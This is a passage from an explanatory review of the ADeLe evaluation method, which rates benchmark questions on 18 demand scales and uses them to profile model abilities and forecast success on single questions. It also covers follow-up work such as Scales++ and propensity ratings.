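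Readers can also use a profile to compare a model's abilities across scales, such as chemistry and logic, but this is riskier than comparing models on one scale. Romero and colleagues point out that the original levels are not calibrated across scales, so an ability of 5 on one scale may be no rarer among people than an ability of 4 on another. They re-estimated the spacing of the levels on each scale, using human test results that a language model had extrapolated to the world population. On the new scales, current models were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

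### A smaller battery

Running more than 16,000 questions takes a long time on slow models, so Zhou and colleagues made a reduced version, ADeLe-Light. For each question, they found the ten others with the most similar demand levels. If the average squared distance to those ten was below 0.21, they marked the question as redundant. They then deleted 90% of the redundant questions at random, which left 6,179 questions in the reduced version.

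The 15 profiles from the smaller set were nearly the same as those from the full battery. This is only mild evidence that abilities are robust to the mix of questions, because the smaller set comes from the same benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the smaller set to compare many models or to run checks during development, and recommend the full battery for final results.

### Newer models and the ceiling at level 5

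Later work has added a few models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that GPT-5 improved in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want. *Tracking AI progress* profiles 21 models, including the original 15 but none of Anthropic's Claude models. On every scale, at least one model is now above level 5.

The Policy Lab sorted the 18 scales into ten groups and fitted straight lines to the best abilities over time. These abilities rose in all ten groups and show no sign of levelling off. The lab also created a human reference point from 183 questions in TIMSS, an international test for 13- and 14-year-olds. It imagined a student who passes every question that at least 20% of real students pass and fails all the others, and calculated that student's abilities much as it would for a model. Models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven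 groups that had enough data.

These trends are least reliable at their recent end. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* acknowledges that the battery has no questions above level 5, so it ranks the strongest models by how reliably they answer questions well below their limits. Such a model's measured ability could rise a lot because it makes fewer careless mistakes, or fall somewhat because a few official answers are wrong.

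In 2025 Zhou and colleagues proposed extending the scales by keeping the present rubrics and writing a second set, from 5 to 10+, for questions that the first set rates 5+. Old ratings would remain valid, and the battery would gain harder questions to match the new levels. The scales are open-ended in principle, but the project's website still offers version 1.0, whose measurements stop at 5, and asks other researchers to contribute further levels.

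### How much do language models reason?

Researchers have published confident claims both that language models can reason and that they cannot. Zhou and colleagues argue that the question should be how much models reason. They rated 20 further benchmarks to show why researchers disagree. The disagreement arises partly because the benchmarks make very different demands, as with MATH500 and the mathematical olympiad problems discussed earlier.

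The easiest tests are GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and SVAMP, whose problems are even simpler, mostly at about level 1 for reasoning. In 2022 and 2023, both were often cited as evidence that language models could reason, while most claims to the contrary came from much harder tests in 2025. One distilled 14B model answers almost every GSM8K question correctly but only 13% of those in the hard version of OlymMATH. According to Microsoft, such gaps reflect "differences in task requirements rather than a change in capability".

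Other benchmarks are hard, but reasoning contributes little to their difficulty. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and developers often cite it when announcing reasoning models. Its highest demands are for knowledge, and its reasoning demands are mostly at level 3. Although it is a harder subset of GPQA, its reasoning levels are slightly lower than the full set's. Much of the difficulty of BIG-Bench Extra Hard comes from long and unusual questions.

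*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, tested models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Performance collapsed as the number of discs grew. Zhou and colleagues reply that extra discs mainly increase volume, while the reasoning demands stay at about levels 2 to 4. This is plausible because ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without error only 36% of the time.

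But this reply depends on how reasoning is defined. The rubrics count length separately from reasoning, whereas a critic might say that a good reasoner should be able to follow a simple procedure for a thousand steps. The ratings show which property of the puzzles changed, but not whether that property is part of reasoning.

The explanation of OlymMATH could also be more exact. Zhou and colleagues attribute the 14B model's drop from 62% on the easy version to 13% on the hard one mainly to a one-level rise in reasoning demands, which occurs near the steepest part of the model's curve. For a logistic curve to fall that far within one level, k must be about 2.4, and a curve that steep drops from 92% to 8% over two levels. The preprint describes some curves as steep, but its examples are attention and calibrating knowns and unknowns, not the reasoning scales. If the reasoning curves are flatter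 than this, smaller increases in metacognition, volume and atypicality probably account for some of the drop. Comparing each benchmark's actual score with the score expected from the model's curves would show how much the reasoning levels explain.

Questions that demand a lot of reasoning and little else are also hard to find. Zhou and colleagues found only a few in their battery, so the top of the reasoning curves mixes reasoning with other demands.

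Success rates fall as reasoning demands rise, so the conclusion in lead author Lexin Zhou's *ADELE technical blog* that AI can reason "only up to a point" is well supported. The blog's further claim that ADeLe can find that point for any model is too strong. ADeLe has separate scales for logic, quantity and abstraction, success declines gradually on each, and for the best models the 50% point lies above level 5, where the battery has no questions.

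The analysis explains how the same model can score very well on one test and very badly on another when both are presented as measures of reasoning. It does less to settle the dispute about how models get their answers, because a model that adapts solutions it has seen before could have the same curve as one that works everything out from the premises. The atypicality scale is meant to help separate the two, but GPT-4o assigned those ratings from the questions alone, without information about each model's training data.

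## Prediction: how well demand levels forecast success

If demand levels and abilities measure something real, comparing them should help forecast which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues make such forecasts with a formula that needs no training and with an assessor trained on a model's past results.

### A formula that averages over the scales

For each scale, the formula subtracts the question's demand from the model's ability and turns the difference into a probability with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The four-scale example from the first section gives these values:

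| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | σ(difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The formula then averages these probabilities. Their ordinary average is 0.67, and their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product), which gives more weight to low values, is still 0.52. Success therefore looks slightly more likely than failure, although Zhou and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a predictable failure. The high values on the other three scales offset the low value on the second, even though that weakness alone is enough to make the model fail.

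With 18 scales, the weakness is even easier to miss. If a model's ability is two levels below the demand on one scale and three levels above it on the other 17, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.85. Multiplying the probabilities without taking a root would make a model seem likely to fail a question that is easy for it on every scale, because 18 probabilities of about 0.95 multiply to only 0.42.

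The full formula also has a nineteenth term, the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 for a question with four options and 0 for an open-ended one. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so, taken literally, the formula gives every model no chance of success on an open-ended question. The chance of guessing would make more sense as a minimum for the predicted chance of success, since a model that picks one of four options at random still succeeds a quarter of the time.

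### The trained assessor and its rivals

The main assessor is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of a set of decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by a series of simple tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above level 3. The inputs are the 18 demand levels and unguessability. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of the 15 subject models on that model's successes and failures on the battery. Unlike the formula, a forest can learn that one excessive demand is enough to make a model fail.

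ADeLe compares its demand-based assessor with two assessors that work from the text of the question. One is a random forest that takes the average of the pretrained GloVe embeddings of the question's words, which discards word order. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model fine-tuned to predict success.

The team used two measures of forecast quality. One of them, AUROC, measures ranking. It is the probability that the assessor gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

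Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely the forecast chances of success match actual success rates. The team sorted the forecasts into ten bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), compared the average forecast in each bin with the actual success rate, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more questions. If the forecasts in a bin average 75% and the model succeeds on 70% of those questions, the gap is 0.05.

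An assessor needs both a low ECE and a high AUROC. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly, so forecasting an 84% chance of success on every question would give an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

There were three tests. For the in-distribution test, the team split the battery into ten parts, trained each assessor on nine and tested it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. The other two tests were out of distribution, with whole tasks or whole benchmarks left out of the training data. The preprint reports these averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

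| | Demand levels | GloVe embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, in distribution | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| AUROC, new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| AUROC, new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| ECE, in distribution | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ECE, new tasks | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| ECE, new benchmarks | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Training time per subject model | 4 seconds (laptop chip) | 160 seconds (laptop chip) | 300 hours (one GPU) |

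On familiar kinds of questions, predictions based on demand levels rank questions by likelihood of success as well as the fine-tuned Llama's predictions do, and they are better calibrated. On new benchmarks, they are better on both measures. The training times don't include producing the ratings, which requires GPT-4o to read every question 18 times.

The GloVe assessor's AUROC of 0.480 is worse than chance, and for GPT-4o it falls to 0.398. This may be partly a side effect of the test. Leaving out an easy benchmark lowers the average success rate in the remaining data, so an assessor that has learned little beyond that average will forecast slightly too low for the easy benchmark, and slightly too high for a hard one. If the team pooled the forecasts for all 20 benchmarks before calculating AUROC, such an assessor would score below 0.5. Pooling would also make the ECE figures look better,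 because forecasts that are too high for one benchmark could offset those that are too low for another.

According to the supplementary information, the untrained formula reaches an AUROC of 0.738 with the geometric mean, 0.741 with the ordinary average and 0.757 with a compromise between the two. Its predicted probabilities are much less reliable, with an ECE of 0.106 at best. The geometric mean has the worst calibration of the three for the eight most accurate models, which is consistent with it underestimating their chances of success on open-ended questions.

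Of these methods, only the formula uses the ability profiles. The random forest learns directly from demand levels and results, so its success supports the demand levels but not the ability profiles.

### Weaker forecasts for reasoning models

AUROC generally falls much more on new benchmarks for reasoning models than for other models, a difference the averages don't show. The drop is between 0.08 and 0.14 for the six reasoning models, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 for the others. For o1, AUROC falls from 0.853 in distribution to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it falls from 0.882 to 0.826.

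The demand levels' advantage over the fine-tuned Llama assessor also nearly disappears for some reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the demand levels score 0.710 for o1 and the assessor scores 0.704. For the largest distilled model, the scores are 0.703 and 0.696. The demand levels remain much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.015 for o1 compared with the assessor's 0.095.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker results out of distribution. The 20 benchmarks make very different combinations of demands, so leaving one out can remove a whole range of combinations from the training data. The battery also has few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. The in-distribution test has the same shortage, yet o1's forecasts were good there, so the shortage can explain the drop only if the hard questions are concentrated in a few benchmarks. Leaving out one of those benchmarks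 would then remove many of the failures the assessor could learn from.

The ADeLe paper predicts that a battery with better coverage would bring forecasts for new benchmarks up to the in-distribution level, but nobody can test this hypothesis until there is a larger battery.

### What the 18 scales add

The supplementary information reports results for assessors with fewer inputs. All the rows below show AUROC for a random forest:

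| Inputs | In distribution | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader groups of scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| 16, without the three extraneous ones | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| The three extraneous ones alone | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating by GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

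The six most important inputs are calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. Zhou and colleagues found them by shuffling the values of one input at a time and measuring how much worse the forecasts became. On new benchmarks, forecasts based on these six are almost as good as those based on all 19.

The team still argues for keeping the full set, because the most important scales differ between model families. Volume is among the top ten for the OpenAI and Llama models but not for the distilled models, where natural sciences ranks fourth. A shorter list chosen for today's models might therefore work poorly for later ones. This argument is reasonable, but it bases the case for 18 scales more on explanation and future use than on the forecasts so far.

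The three extraneous inputs predict success surprisingly well on familiar questions, given that they are meant to exclude thinking and knowledge. Much of a model's success on these benchmarks apparently depends on how long and unusual a question is and how easy its answer is to guess. The three inputs predict success much less well on new benchmarks, where their AUROC is 0.644.

The last row is the most demanding comparison, for which Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 without a rubric. The full set of inputs scores 0.110 higher than this single rating in distribution and 0.106 higher on new tasks, but only 0.048 higher on new benchmarks. For the 14B and 32B distilled models, the single rating is slightly better on new benchmarks (0.703 against 0.691, and 0.710 against 0.703).

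(The captions of the two supplementary tables with these out-of-distribution results seem to be swapped. The table labelled as new benchmarks compares its numbers with ADeLe's result for new tasks, and the other does the reverse. The figures here follow those comparisons. Little depends on this for the single rating, whose two averages are 0.704 and 0.699.)

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the single rating. It has only five possible values, so many questions tie, and it is used without unguessability, which is trivial to calculate and is one of the strongest inputs. Adding unguessability and using a finer scale might narrow the gap further. The demand levels have a clearer advantage in calibration, with an ECE of 0.037 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.090 for the single rating.

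Zhou and colleagues also tried two existing classifications of tasks. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use, sorts learning goals from remembering facts to evaluating ideas. Miller and Tang's classification sorts requests to language models into types such as summarising and looking up information. Both did worse than the single difficulty rating. Combining them with that rating helped a little, but the best combination reached only 0.711 on new benchmarks.

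### Were the rivals strong enough?

Averaged word embeddings are a weak baseline by current standards. The fine-tuned Llama is a stronger one, but it has only 8 billion parameters, while the demand levels come from the much more capable GPT-4o. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of using a more capable model to assess the questions.

The supplementary information makes it possible to separate them, because the team also had a Llama model of the same size apply the rubrics:

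| AUROC | In distribution | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, rated by GPT-4o | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Rubrics, rated by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

When the models reading the questions are the same size, rubric-based predictions are worse on familiar questions and new tasks. They are still better on new benchmarks, but their lead shrinks from 0.055 to 0.022. So the lead on new tasks seems to come from GPT-4o reading the questions better, while part of the lead on new benchmarks comes from the rubrics. Rubric-based predictions also remain better calibrated when the small Llama rates the questions.

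The paper omits some obvious comparisons. The team could have asked GPT-4o directly how likely a given model was to succeed, or asked each subject model about its own chances, as Kadavath and colleagues did in 2022. They could also have combined demand levels with a strong text-based assessor.

The preprint does not include a simpler baseline that forecasts each question from the average success rate on its task. Its only baseline of this kind is the overall average, which has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition. Task averages would do better because olympiad problems, for instance, are harder than questions about dates. An assessor can get part of its in-distribution score by recognising the type of question from its demand levels and forecasting the usual result for that type.

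*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* trained random forests on the 18 demand levels of just 360 questions about time, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. For GPT-4o with a neutral prompt, the AUROC was 0.654, far below the 0.882 on the whole battery. The much smaller training set explains some of the difference, but ranking similar questions is probably also harder than separating easy types from hard ones.

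### GPT-4o as both rater and subject

The assessor predicts GPT-4o's results better than any other model's, but GPT-4o also rated the questions. This may be circular, because GPT-4o might give high ratings to questions it tends to get wrong, and its ratings would then contain information about its own failures.

Zhou and colleagues answer by changing the rater. GPT-4o remains the most predictable model in distribution when DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-3.1-8B assigns the levels. Its lead over the runner-up, Llama-3.1-405B, hardly changes either:

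| Rater | AUROC for GPT-4o | AUROC for Llama-3.1-405B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.870 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.876 | 0.864 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.011 |

If GPT-4o's ratings predicted its own failures especially well, its lead should shrink when another model rates the questions. On new benchmarks, GPT-4o leads by 0.008 with its own ratings and trails by 0.008 with DeepSeek-V3's, so any benefit from rating its own questions is small. The average results with DeepSeek-V3 as rater (0.835, 0.809 and 0.739) are also close to those with GPT-4o, so the method doesn't depend on a particular rater.

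The team's other reply is weaker. On questions that people had also rated, the team checked whether GPT-4o's disagreements with the human ratings correlated with its wrong answers. The average correlation was −0.06, which the team calls little to no association. But the correlations for individual scales range from −0.35 to 0.38, and positive and negative values cancel out in the average. With about 50 questions per scale, we would expect only one of the 18 correlations to fall beyond ±0.28 by chance, but five do. The samples are too small to determine the cause.

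The team had dropped questions on which GPT-4o's answers were hard to grade, so GPT-4o's results may contain fewer grading errors. That would also make them easier to predict, even with a different rater.

### Adding propensities

Demand levels describe what a question requires, but a model can fail for reasons other than lack of ability, such as declining to answer too often or guessing too readily. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends the method to such tendencies, which it calls propensities.

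More ability never hurts, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. The paper gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model would pick the last option and a very cautious one the first, and both would be wrong. Each question therefore has an ideal band instead of a single level, and the chance of success is

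P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the strength of the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band, a is the steepness, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. If the band has no upper end, this turns into the ordinary logistic curve for abilities.

On the 360 questions about time, the researchers used prompts to make models more or less inclined to answer beyond their knowledge. Adding a rating for this propensity to the 18 demand levels raised the average AUROC by just under 0.02.

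They then tried six benchmarks from the ADeLe battery that were not designed to test propensities. Ratings for three propensities made no significant difference in distribution. On benchmarks left out of training, the ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of 12 models. This gain is modest and comes where the original assessor is weakest. All 12 models answered the same six benchmarks, so the gain may not carry over to other benchmarks.

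Several of the paper's researchers also worked on ADeLe, so it is not an independent check of the forecasts.

### Uses so far

In *Scales++*, an outside team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the scales to estimate a model's score on a large benchmark from a small sample of its questions. They grouped questions with similar demand levels, tested the model on one question from each group, and weighted each result by the size of its group. They combined this estimate with a second one from logistic curves fitted to the demand levels. Other methods choose the sample using the results of hundreds of earlier models, which may not exist for a new benchmark.

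Their main test used six benchmarks with 28,659 questions in total. The table shows the average error in percentage points:

| Share of questions used | Demand levels | Random sample | Best method based on earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.5% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The ratings help most with very small samples, and their advantage over random sampling soon disappears as samples grow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions, using demand levels gave lower errors than random sampling at all three sample sizes tested. With 1% of the questions, the error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random sampling. That test covered only six models, but it suggests that GPT-4o's ratings can be useful even for questions it mostly cannot answer. Results on single benchmarks were mixed.

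This is good evidence that the demand levels contain useful information about questions. However, Bean and colleagues forecast total scores rather than success on single questions, so their work does not replicate the main result.

*Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses demand ratings to guide how a model works on a problem rather than to forecast whether it will succeed. A language model rates the problem from 0 to 5 on 16 dimensions, many with the same names as ADeLe's. The system then retrieves advice for each of the four highest-rated dimensions, such as to check the reasoning before moving on.

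Zhou and colleagues propose three further uses: routing each question to a suitable model, defining safe operating areas in which a model is reliable enough, and refusing questions that a model would probably get wrong. They did not test any of these with ADeLe. In earlier research that they cite, a different kind of assessor, a small language model, rejected in advance nearly half of the questions that a larger model would have got wrong.

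In the in-distribution results, the assessor gave o1 a more than 90% chance of answering correctly on 8,926 of the 16,108 questions, and its forecasts were close to the actual success rates. This suggests a possible safe operating area, since a company could let o1 answer only such questions. But the company would need the forecasts most for unfamiliar questions, where they are less reliable.

A router has to find questions on which one model fails and another succeeds, and AUROC for one model at a time does not measure this. If the same questions are hard for both models, each model's assessor could rank questions well and still be of little help in choosing between the models.

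Cost is another obstacle, since 18 calls to GPT-4o before each answer could easily cost more than the answer. Bean and colleagues needed a week to rate their 28,659 questions with GPT-4o. They also trained a small network to imitate its ratings. The network rated the questions in under 20 minutes, and benchmark scores estimated from its ratings had similar errors. Such a network might make routing affordable, but they did not test it on forecasts for single questions.
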